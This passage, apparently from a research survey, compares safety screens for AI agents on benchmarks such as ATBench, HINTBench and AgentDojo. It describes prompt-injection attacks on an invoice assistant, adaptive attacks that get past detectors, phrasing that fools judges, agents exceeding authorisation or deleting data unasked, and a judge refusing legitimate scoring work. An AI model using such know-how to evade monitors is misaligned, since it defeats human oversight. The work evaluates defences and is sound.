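On R-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash was the best choice for most purposes, catching 92.3% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagging about 1.5% of the safe ones. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B caught 98.0% of the unsafe records but flagged about 15% of the safe ones. A judge's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another, and the ranking of the judges also changes between tests. Gemini 3 Flash missed nearly half of the unsafe runs in ATBench.

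The ATBench runs probably favour both AgentDoG and GPT-5.2. AgentDoG's developers used the same kind of generator for the test as for the model's training data, although with a separate library of tools. GPT-5.2 helped to label the test by voting on every run, along with Gemini 3 Pro, QwQ and DeepSeek-V3.2. The four models agreed on 273 runs, and people checked only a fifth of those. Two people reviewed each of the other 227.

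If GPT-5.2 gives the same verdicts in the test as it did in the vote, it automatically gets those 273 runs right. Its overall accuracy of 90% then means it got about 177 of the 227 disputed runs (78%) right.

### Different scores under the name ATBench

AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B has an F1 of 93.0% on ATBench in the AgentDoG paper, but only 71.1% in the ATBench paper by Li and colleagues. The difference is mainly due to its false-positive rate, which is 10% in the first paper and about 61% in the second.

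AgentDoG uses a version of the benchmark with 500 runs and 1,575 tools, while Li and colleagues use one with 1,000 runs and 2,084 tools. The labels also differ in origin, since people audited every run in the larger version. That version pairs safe and unsafe runs built from the same scenario, which may explain why false alarms increased so much. A guard that had learned to associate certain topics with danger would flag both runs in a pair. Differences in the prompt could also contribute.

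GPT-5.2's F1 of 90.7% likewise belongs to the 500-run version, so a lower score for it elsewhere doesn't necessarily mean that one of the papers made a mistake. Before comparing two scores, a reader should check three things:

- The version of the test set, including its size and its share of unsafe runs.
- The prompt each screen received, since a guard usually gets its own and a judge gets one that the researchers wrote.
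- The rule for labels, such as whether a doubtful call counts as unsafe.

Feng and colleagues also report results on the 500-run version, but their figures for every existing model are identical to those in the AgentDoG paper to the last digit. The figures appear to be copied, so they don't confirm the original results. The table also leaves out AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, which had the highest F1. BraveGuard's own guard had a recall of 95.2% on these runs, and its accuracy implies false alarms on about 22% of the safe ones. It is level with the larger AgentDoG models and behind the 4-billion-parameter one.

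### TS-Guard and the judgment of single calls

The tests so far use finished runs. TS-Bench, which Mou and colleagues built to train and test TS-Guard, asks for a verdict on one proposed call. Its test data comes from three sources. In AgentHarm, users ask the agent for harmful things. ASB includes malicious requests, injections and tools that are harmful in themselves. AgentDojo has only injections. The figures below count controversial calls as unsafe, and each cell gives recall and then the false-positive rate:

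| Screen | Type | AgentHarm (731 calls) | ASB (5,237 calls) | AgentDojo (1,220 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Trained on single calls | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | Trajectory guard | 96% / 91% | 52% / 37% | 97% / 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Content guard | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 46% / 23% | 27% / 9% | 92% / 25% |

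TS-Guard has by far the best results on ASB and AgentDojo. It had an advantage on ASB because some of its training data came from three other domains of the same benchmark. Mou and colleagues kept the test domains separate, but the training data still included ASB's style of attack. Many of the ASB calls use a tool whose description reveals that it is harmful, and most of the other models failed to flag these calls.

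On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls but flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues think an injection anywhere in the history was enough to make GPT-4o flag the proposed call, even if the call was unrelated to the injection. If so, the invoice assistant would have trouble paying any genuine invoice after opening the attacker's email.

Content guards generally do poorly, but the AgentHarm results are a partial exception. TS-Guard has the highest F1 there, at 90.2%, compared with 86.4% for Llama Guard 3, a content guard. But 72% of these calls count as unsafe, so F1 gives little weight to false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 18% of the safe calls, compared with 46% for TS-Guard, and many operators would prefer its results on this set. When the user's own words show the harmful purpose, a content guard has the kind of evidence it was built to classify.

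TS-Bench doesn't test a strong judge, so it doesn't show that TS-Guard beats one. The three general models it tests are GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and two models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even Qwen3-8B separated safe from unsafe AgentDojo calls better than GPT-4o did.

### The false alarms missing from BraveGuard's table

Feng and colleagues tested many more screens on the same runs. They took tasks from AgentHazard-Strongest, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, and had the OpenClaw agent attempt them with each of four language models. They don't report the false-positive rate, but we can calculate it from the accuracy $A$, recall $R$ and $F_1$ they give for every screen.

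The definition of $F_1$ gives the precision $P$. Next, let $p$ be the share of runs that are unsafe. The screen makes two kinds of error: it misses a share $p(1-R)$ of all runs, and it raises $1/P - 1$ false alarms for every correct flag, which comes to a share $pR(1/P-1)$. The two shares must add up to $1-A$, so

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}, \qquad p = \frac{1-A}{1-R+R(1/P-1)}.$$

Dividing the false alarms by the share of safe runs gives

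$$\text{false-positive rate} = R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the GPT-5.4 judge on runs by the GPT-5.5 agent, the published accuracy is 74.14%, the recall 85.13% and the F1 83.00%. The precision is then 81%, the unsafe share 74% and the false-positive rate 57%. In whole numbers, the judge flagged 166 of 195 unsafe runs and 39 of 68 safe ones. The same calculation for the other screens gives the last column of this table:

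| Screen | Type | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate (recovered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | None | 74.1% | 100% | 100% |
| BraveGuard-Qwen3-Guard-8B | Trajectory guard | 83.7% | 91.3% | 38% |
| BraveGuard-Llama-Guard-8B | Trajectory guard | 82.5% | 92.8% | 47% |
| BraveGuard-Qwen3-Guard-4B | Trajectory guard | 81.0% | 88.7% | 41% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | Trajectory guard | 65.0% | 60.5% | 22% |
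| AgentDoG-Llama3.1-8B | Trajectory guard | 64.3% | 59.0% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | Judge | 74.1% | 85.1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 57.8% | 53.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Judge | 57.4% | 53.3% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | Judge | 33.6% | 13.9% | 10% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Content guard | 33.5% | 13.3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Content guard | 27.0% | 3.6% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Content guard | 26.2% | 1.0% | 1% |

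Accuracy is a poor measure here. The best judge is exactly as accurate as a rule that flags every run, and AgentDoG is less accurate than that rule even though it clearly has some ability to separate safe from unsafe runs. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent's 263 runs, 244 are unsafe, so flagging every run would be 92.8% accurate, while the best screen in the study reached 90.9%. The false-positive rates for that agent are based on only 19 safe runs.

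BraveGuard's headline comparison also uses a weak baseline. Feng and colleagues say that accuracy rises from 38.8% for existing guards to 82.4% for theirs, but the 38.8% is an average over seven guards, five of which are content guards that catch almost nothing on these runs. Compared with AgentDoG alone, accuracy rises from about 65% to 82.4%.

BraveGuard still outperforms the judges after the correction. All three of its guards caught more unsafe runs than GPT-5.4 did and raised fewer false alarms. The advantage is clearest on the runs by the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, where GPT-5.4 and BraveGuard-Llama-Guard-8B each caught 155 of 187 unsafe runs, but GPT-5.4 flagged 38 of the 76 safe runs while the guard flagged 13. On the GPT-5.5 agent's runs, AgentDoG also had higher recall and fewer false alarms than both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash judges.

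These false-positive rates are a poor guide to how often a screen would flag ordinary work, because the safe runs also come from attack tasks. They contain much of the same suspicious material, which makes them hard to classify. A screen that flags half of them might flag very few invoice payments that contain no such material.

The test labels may also be a problem, because Feng and colleagues don't describe how they were produced. If the module that labelled the training runs also labelled the test runs, the comparison favours BraveGuard's guards.

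Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge instead of the stronger GPT-5.5 because GPT-5.5 refused too often to provide consistent scores on complete unsafe runs. An operator who used GPT-5.5 as a judge with the same prompt would have faced the same refusals.

BraveGuard did far worse on R-Judge, where its 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard had an accuracy of 57.8%. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 80% of the safe records. Feng and colleagues call 57.8% the best accuracy in their comparison, which contains only three weak models. AgentDoG's table gives 90.8% for GPT-5.2 and 91.8% for AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark.

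### Long runs with no attacker

Agents also cause harm when nobody attacks them, as in the unasked deletion. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, tested this case separately. In their runs the user's request is harmless, the tools work as described and no result contains an attack. The agent goes wrong by itself, in one of five ways:

- It exceeds what the user authorised.
- It relies on a tool or permission that it doesn't have.
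- It states facts without evidence.
- It skips a required check or confirmation.
- It loses track of what has already happened.

Only failures with serious consequences are meant to count, such as a wrong payment or a leak of private notes.

Wang and colleagues generated safe runs, introduced one to three faults into some of them, and rewrote the rest of those runs to follow from the faults. The runs average 24 steps, more than twice as many as ATBench's. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates, and only runs that all three accepted could enter the test. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but removes ambiguous cases, which are probably common in practice.

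The main set has 400 unsafe and 136 safe runs, so flagging everything would be 74.6% accurate.

| Screen | Type | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human evaluators | People | 94.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 87.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Judge | 85.5% | 40.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Judge | 83.0% | 15.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge | 75.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 34.5% | 2.2% |
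| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | Trajectory guard | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| AgentDoG-Llama3.1-8B | Trajectory guard | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| ShieldAgent | Trajectory guard | 80.5% | 74.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Content guard | 10.5% | 8.8% |

The AgentDoG models flagged nearly every run and Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none, so none of these models could usefully distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. The strong judges could tell them apart, although GPT-5.5 raised many false alarms and every judge did worse than people.

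The judges had a large advantage, however, because their prompt described all five kinds of failure in detail and included an instruction to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. The guards used their own standard prompts, which don't cover these categories. Wang and colleagues therefore present the guard results as a test of how well existing guards transfer, not as a limit on what an adapted guard could do. The judges' instructions weren't sufficient on their own, since Qwen3-8B received them too and missed about two thirds of the unsafe runs.

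More reasoning didn't reliably make the judges more accurate. Wang and colleagues scored each judge by averaging its F1 for unsafe runs and its F1 for safe ones. GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.0% at low reasoning effort to 68.8% at high effort, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 79.1% without extended thinking to 75.3% with the largest thinking budget.

In another test, closer to the conditions a gate works under, Wang and colleagues cut off 400 unsafe runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with 400 prefixes of safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell to 40.3% and its false-positive rate to 6.5%. GPT-5.5 had the highest recall of the judges, at 45%. The AgentDoG models still caught more than 90% of the unsafe runs, but they also flagged at least 79% of the safe prefixes.

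Recall would be lower on short records even if the judges assessed them as well as finished runs, because a finished run gives a judge more chances to detect a problem. The benchmark has about 2.3 risky steps per unsafe run. If a judge had an independent 40% chance of detecting each one, it would flag about 69% of the finished unsafe runs. That accounts for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decline. The rest may come from evidence that appears only after the action, such as an error message that the agent then ignores.

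Identifying the risky step is also hard. On finished runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 located only 59% of the risky steps, even when answers within three steps of the right one counted as correct. A gate that reacts three steps late may be too late to block an unsafe action, such as a payment.

The results were less lopsided on 60 runs that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from safety audits of real office agents, where GPT-5.5 and ShieldAgent tied for first place. The set has only 30 safe and 30 unsafe runs, so the ranking is unreliable, but the tie is a reason not to dismiss trajectory guards based on the synthetic runs alone.

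### Does specialised training beat general ability?

People who argue for trained guards often rely on several claims at once, and the evidence doesn't support them all equally.

Training a model on agent runs clearly improves its screening. AgentDoG's training more than doubled the recall of Qwen2.5-7B on ATBench at the same false-positive rate, and BraveGuard's training turned three content guards that caught almost nothing into the best screens in its study. Other safety training is a poor substitute. Content guards have had plenty of it, but on most agent runs they do worse than a general model with a decent prompt. TraceSafe also found in favour of general models, although its headline result pools seven guardrails and so can't be used to compare trajectory guards with the rest.

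It is much less certain that the improvement extends to harms outside the training data. AgentDoG did well on attacks and risks like those it was trained on, but it flagged around nine in ten safe runs on HINTBench as unsafe. Its taxonomy includes mistakes that come from the agent's own reasoning, so a guard can evidently fail to detect a risk in an unfamiliar kind of run even when its taxonomy covers that risk.

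Whether guards beat judges depends heavily on the judge, so an average over "LLM judges" hides most of the variation. TS-Guard easily beat GPT-4o on ASB and AgentDojo, and BraveGuard's guards caught about 90% of unsafe runs where Qwen3.5 Flash caught only 14% of the same runs. Results against stronger judges are mixed. BraveGuard beat GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw runs, and AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B was about level with GPT-5.2 on ATBench, but Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1 on R-Judge, and several judges were far better than AgentDoG on HINTBench.

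Most of the comparisons also aren't neutral. AgentDoG was trained on runs from a generator like ATBench's, TS-Guard on other parts of ASB, and BraveGuard on runs by the agent used in its main test. On HINTBench, the judges' prompts included the benchmark's definition of "unsafe". In each case, the side that did best already had something close to the test's criteria, either through training or in its prompt. The comparison on R-Judge is the closest to neutral, and there the best judge and the best guard differ by only a few points of F1.

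This suggests that a company with labelled runs from its own agent could train a small guard to match a strong judge on the harms those runs contain. The guard probably wouldn't catch other harms without raising many false alarms. A judge is probably the safer choice for a company with a clear written policy but few labelled examples, if the judge is a strong model and the company has measured the judge's error rates.

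### Required steps left undone

Every test so far checks whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. An agent can also cause harm by failing to do something it should have done. Suppose the invoice assistant copies supplier bank details to a shared folder while it matches payments, and the user has allowed this. If it finishes without deleting the copy, anyone with access to the folder can read the details, even though the assistant made no unsafe tool call that a screen could have blocked.

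*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from BraveGuard's) calls such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. In one real run, a coding agent added a "remember me" option to a web application for managing backups. The functional tests passed, but the agent never added a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working.

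The paper first measures how often agents take forbidden actions or leave obligations unfulfilled on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's code is secure as well as functional. Among GLM-5.3's runs that passed the functional tests, 80.8% failed the safety tests. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the failures and found a forbidden action in 30.0% of the runs that passed the functional tests and an unfulfilled obligation in 56.9%. Some runs had both. If those labels are right, a guard that caught every forbidden action but no unfulfilled obligations would miss about 63% of the unsafe runs. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figure is 56%. Omissions are an especially likely cause of insecure code, so the share may be lower for agents that send emails or pay bills.

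Feng, Zhang and colleagues built ObligationBench from real runs by coding agents to test whether a guard can list every missing step in a run. It has 120 runs with an average of 2.8 missing steps and 120 runs of the same tasks with none. GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates and drafted the answers, and two software engineers reviewed each one. Before discussing their differences, the engineers agreed on the complete list in 82% of cases, so people also find the task fairly hard.

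Among 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall, at 49.0%, but it gave the exact list of missing steps only 9.2% of the time. The highest rate for giving the exact list was 10.0%. Models did worse when an obligation arose early in the run and when there were several obligations. This seems plausible, because the guard has to keep track of each obligation through the whole record and check whether any later step satisfied it.

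Specialised training helped here as well but did not solve the problem. ObligationGuard, trained on 40,000 synthetic examples, reached a recall of 57.5% and an exact-match rate of 21.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol both planned the training scenarios and drafted the benchmark's answers, so part of the gain may come from learning that model's criteria for what counts as an obligation.

It is unclear from the published exact-match rates how many false alarms the models raised. A guard that never reported anything would be exactly right on the 120 runs with nothing missing, which make up half of the benchmark. If the rates cover all 240 runs, every model did worse than that guard and must have falsely reported many obligations as missing. If they cover only the other 120 runs, they don't measure false alarms at all.

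A screen for omissions is best run when the agent tries to end the task. Before then, a missing step may be one the agent hasn't reached yet, so checking before each call would raise constant false alarms. The screen should tell the agent what remains to be done. Feng, Zhang and colleagues found that help from the 8-billion-parameter ObligationGuard raised an agent's rate of secure task completion from 6.5% to 15.1%.

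## Accuracy on injected instructions

Screens for prompt injection do one of two jobs. A text detector reads what a tool returned and looks for a planted instruction. A deviation check reads the action the agent proposes and asks whether it still serves the user's request. Both go by the name "injection detection", but they go wrong on different invoice cases:

| Case | Text detector | Deviation check |
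|---|---|---|
| Clean payment | Should find nothing, but may mistake a supplier's ordinary instruction for an attack | Should pass the payment, but may flag a necessary step that looks unrelated |
| Ignored injection | Should find the planted text, but if the harness then ends the run, the genuine invoices go unpaid | Should pass the payments, which are all genuine |
| Followed injection | Should find the planted text, but may miss it if it reads like a normal supplier notice | Should flag the transfer, but may miss it because the user did ask for payments |
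| Unasked deletion | Finds nothing, because nobody planted anything, and the deletion goes ahead | Should flag the deletion, but may accept it as tidying up after the payments |

The text detector's main problem is that it doesn't take into account what the user wants. Business email is full of instructions, such as "please quote reference 4471", and the agent should follow some of them. AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks on which Zheng and colleagues test StepGuard, includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a screen that removed every instruction would keep the agent from completing the user's tasks there.

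A deviation check knows the request, but it can't object when the request itself is harmful, because the harmful action serves it.

A text detector can also use the user's request. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a prompted model that receives the user's task along with each tool result and removes any injection that asks for something unrelated to the task. This model should leave the reference number in. But a demand to pay one more account is arguably related to paying invoices, so a model that followed its prompt literally might leave that in too.

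### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Much of the evidence on both kinds of screen comes from AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. That gives

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

attack cases. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal comes about, and utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Ordinary code measures both by inspecting the state of the environment, for instance whether money reached the attacker's account. The designers avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection that fools the agent might fool the grader too.

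Most of these attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, but in 17% of cases the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple defence in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads any outside data, and this alone cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The fraudulent invoice payment is among the harder 17%, so a deviation check can score well on AgentDojo and still be poor at catching it.

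The same study tested ProtectAI's classifier, an early trained text detector that checked each tool result and stopped the agent if it flagged an injection. The classifier raised so many false alarms that utility fell sharply.

### PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on the same runs

LlamaFirewall includes both a learned classifier, PromptGuard 2, and an LLM judge, AlignmentCheck, and its 2025 evaluation compares them directly. Chennabasappa and colleagues used stored AgentDojo runs by ten language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model had attempted every task once without an attack and once with an injection in a fixed wording. PromptGuard 2 read the user's messages and the tool results. AlignmentCheck prompted Llama 4 Maverick, a general model, to compare each of the agent's actions with the user's request, without showing it the tool results.

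| Screen | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped 84% of the attacks that would have succeeded, compared with 57% for PromptGuard 2. But it also raised more false alarms. The fall in utility implies that it flagged about 10% of the harmless runs in which the agent had completed the task, while PromptGuard 2 flagged 1.5%.

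PromptGuard 2 missed 43% of the successful attacks, AlignmentCheck missed 16%, and both missed 10%. Using both screens helped less than one might expect, because they would both have missed only about 7% if their misses were independent. The attacks that AlignmentCheck missed were evidently harder than average for PromptGuard 2 as well.

These results may overstate the protection. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that the runs cover a narrow class of attack, and that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against a wider range. They also counted an attack as stopped if either screen flagged the run at any point, which could include flags raised after the harmful call, too late for a gate to block it.

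AlignmentCheck's prompt is lenient. It tells the model to assume, when in doubt, that an action is not misaligned, and to pass actions that are related to the request but don't directly further it. The invoice assistant's extra transfer and its deletion of "duplicate" suppliers could both pass under these instructions.

The first version of Meta's PromptGuard tried to detect any attempt to redirect the agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it didn't know the user's intent. Meta therefore limited the second version to explicit jailbreak phrasing and left the rest to a separate screen, AlignmentCheck. On Meta's own test of 300 attacks and 300 harmless scenarios, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. That result depends on a capable model. With small Llama models, the false-positive rate was much higher, and on AgentDojo they blocked attacks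 only by severely reducing the agent's utility.

### What happens after a block

A stored run can't show how an agent reacts when a screen blocks it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran gates on a live agent, a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, in 949 attack cases from a later version of AgentDojo. The gates were general Qwen models that scored each proposed call for risk:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
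|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The larger judge's reduction could be chance. The smaller judge's is real, but came mainly from blocking most calls. A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would let through 22% of the attacks that need a single call, or about 10 of the 45, and fewer of those that need several. In the workspace environment, no attack succeeded without a gate. The smaller judge still blocked 85% of the calls there, and the agent completed 16% of its tasks instead of 26%.

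Ray then reran 389 of the cases with and without each gate and compared them one by one. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was in place. The larger judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in place. Ray attributes these added successes to blocks changing what the agent does next, which sometimes leads it to a different attack. That seems plausible, though some of these cases are probably ordinary variation between runs, since without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded on the same 389 cases in one run and 38 in another.

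Another of Ray's tests measures whether a judge can use the source of an instruction, which a deviation check requires. It takes one tool call from each of 123 AgentDojo tasks and builds two identically worded records around it. The instruction for the call comes from the user in the authorised version and from a tool result in the unauthorised one. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the unauthorised version as riskier, with a tie counting as half, so a judge that considers only the call would score 50%. Judges with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 50%, 56% and 97%. Even a fairly small model can therefore use the source of an instruction when the record states it clearly. Real runs are messier, and Ray doesn't claim that the 97% would carry over to them.

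### Llama Guard 3 and small test suites

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, the content guard. It caught 85% of the violations in a curated set of 60 tool calls and wrongly flagged 9% of the safe ones. On AgentDojo material, it caught 54% and wrongly flagged 10%. Ray attributes the gap to the guard's focus on harmful content.

The 54% comes from a test of 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals, each written as a bare instruction with no tool call or history, so it doesn't measure performance on real AgentDojo runs. One of the goals is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, which looks like an ordinary request unless one knows that the user didn't make it. The sample is also small. 54% is 19 of the 35 goals, which gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 70%. When Mou and colleagues gave the same guard actual AgentDojo calls with their history, it caught only 22% of the unsafe ones.

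Llama Guard 3 answers only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has one pair of error rates. Ray's other judges give a risk score from 0 to 100, and each threshold gives a different pair. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. With $n_u$ unsafe items, $n_s$ safe items and scores $s$, it equals

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_u n_s} \sum_{i\,\text{unsafe}} \; \sum_{j\,\text{safe}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right).$$

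The AUC is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. Suppose two unsafe transfers score 90 and 40, and three safe ones score 10, 30 and 60. The unsafe transfer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUC of the same judge varies a lot between AgentDojo's environments:

| Environment | User requests | Attackers' goals | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
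|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

On Slack, the smallest Qwen model does worse than guessing and the largest does worse than the middle one. Neither result means much, because Slack has only five attacker goals. Each goal accounts for a fifth of all the pairs, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.20, which is more than the 0.18 gap between the two larger Qwen models.

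Pooling the four environments helps, but not enough to rank the judges. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across 23 of the judges, and none was demonstrably better than Gemma 9B, which scored 0.81. The AUC also does not show how judges differ at low false-positive rates, the part of the curve that matters most to an operator. Three judges with an AUC near 0.81 had visibly different curves in that range.

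The shortage of unsafe examples also limits how well an operator can set a threshold. Ray used a method called conformal calibration, which takes the scores of $n$ known violations and, for a target miss rate $\delta$, sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor.$$

If $k$ is 0, the gate has to block everything. At a target of 5%, $k$ is 0 whenever $n$ is below 19. Half of the 35 goals is 17 or 18, so every judge blocked everything. At a target of 10%, Gemma 9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the users' requests.

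### How DriftNet tells resisted attacks from followed ones

Pinjari and Saint-Germain designed DriftNet to distinguish between an agent merely being exposed to a planted instruction, resisting it and following it. DriftNet uses AgentDrift's labels for benign steps, injection points and hijacked steps, and adds a fourth, failed injection, for a step that contains a planted instruction the agent resisted. When the invoice assistant opens the attacker's email, that step is a failed injection if the assistant then ignores the email, and an injection point if it makes the transfer. The label depends on what the agent does afterwards, so no text detector could assign it from the email alone.

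In the training data, a step is labeled hijacked only if it serves an attacker, so a deletion that the agent makes on its own initiative would presumably be labeled benign.

DriftNet is small for a guard. A fixed sentence encoder turns each step, including the agent's reasoning and the tool result, into a list of 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the addresses in the call, mainly whether an email or web address is outside the user's known contacts. A network of about 1.8 million parameters takes the whole run as input and outputs one overall verdict and a label for each step. DriftNet does not need access to the agent's own model.

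On the test runs it caught 763 of 775 successful attacks and raised 14 false alarms on 947 other runs. It also identified the exact step where the injection entered in 98.7% of the attacked runs. The comparison with the crude keyword classifier shows where reading the whole sequence helps:

| How the agent followed the injection | Test runs | Crude classifier's recall | DriftNet's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
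| Every later step served the attacker | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| One or two steps, then back to the task | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Continued the task and acted later | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

The test tasks come from templates that don't appear in the training data, so DriftNet couldn't have memorised them. Otherwise, the test runs resembled the training runs. Llama 3.3 70B generated all of them, and both sets cover the same five domains, including banking and email. Many of the fictional companies whose names can reveal the label also appear in both. Recall was lowest in banking, at 95.5%. Pinjari and Saint-Germain haven't tested DriftNet on runs generated by another model, on real agents, or on runs longer than 11 steps.

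They also tested it only on finished runs. They suggest that it could score a growing prefix instead, but give no results for that.

In 11 of the 12 runs DriftNet missed, the hijacked action, such as freezing a bank card, involved no outside address. The invoice assistant may have the same weakness, because a transfer to an unknown account number wouldn't register in the four address features either. An operator would probably need to add a feature that checks whether the account is on file. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because 11 of the 12 missed runs had an estimated attack probability below 0.12.

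### Attackers who adapt

The results so far come from fixed sets of attacks. A fixed set shows how often a screen catches those particular attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Suppose a screen misses 2% of the ways to word an injection, and the attacker tries $k$ of them at random. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^k,$$

which is 64% after 50 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this. One whose attempts all resemble each other will do worse.

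When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024, they warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but isn't robust. They intended others to add new attacks to the benchmark. Even choosing the best of four stock wordings for each case raised attack success by about 10 points. Many later papers still used the original wordings and reported a single success rate.

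In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Their system automatically searches for injections that work against a given agent and its defence. It receives only the result of each attempt, success or failure, without access to the model's weights or information about which defence is in use. This is a realistic assumption, since an attacker who tries to redirect payments can see whether the money arrives. They tested ten defences and five agent models.

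PIGuard, a trained text detector, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacker's attempts succeeded. On the same agent, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls instead of trying to recognise injections. Web agents seem to have the same problem. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study whose adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections, and another whose attacks bypassed all eight injection defences it tested.

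Text detectors are especially vulnerable because the attacker controls the wording they classify. A deviation check evaluates the action, which the attacker can't change freely without giving up the goal. But the attacker can choose a goal that resembles the user's task, or try to influence the judge itself. In one of Ray's experiments, adding the same short phrase, not tuned to any judge, to every attacker's goal raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Two Claude 4.5 models showed no increase. A judge that never sees tool results is harder to influence this way, though Chennabasappa and colleagues still list such attacks among AlignmentCheck's risks.

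Attack success also depends on how much the user specifies. Ma and colleagues sort requests into those that state the action and all its details, those that state the action but leave details to the material the agent reads, and those that leave even the action open. Attacks succeeded far more often on the third kind. "Pay this month's invoices" states the action but leaves the amounts and account numbers to the emails. "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" leaves everything open, so almost any instruction in an email could pass for what the user wanted, and a deviation check has very little to compare the agent's actions with.

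## Transfer across agents, trace formats, policies and vendors

An operator almost never runs a screen under the conditions in which researchers tested it. The company with the invoice assistant has its own agent, logs, bank and payment rules, and it may change any of them later. Whether a screen will still work is really five questions, and each needs a different test:

| What changes | Example for the invoice assistant | Test that would isolate the change |
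|---|---|---|
| Agent backbone | The company moves the assistant to a newer language model | The same tasks and screen, with runs by several models |
| Trace format | A new harness writes the log as JSON instead of a chat transcript | The same runs, written out both ways |
| Tools or websites | The company switches to another bank | Runs with tools or sites that don't appear in the training data, labelled by the same rules |
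| Policy | A new rule requires a second approval for payments above $10,000 | The same run under two policies that call for opposite verdicts |
| Vendor of the screening model | The judge moves from one company's model to another's | The same prompt, cases and threshold with both models |

Published tests rarely change the agent, trace format, policy or vendor one at a time. A new benchmark usually has its own tools, trace format and labelling rules, so when accuracy drops, it's unclear which of these differences caused it.

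### A new model behind the agent

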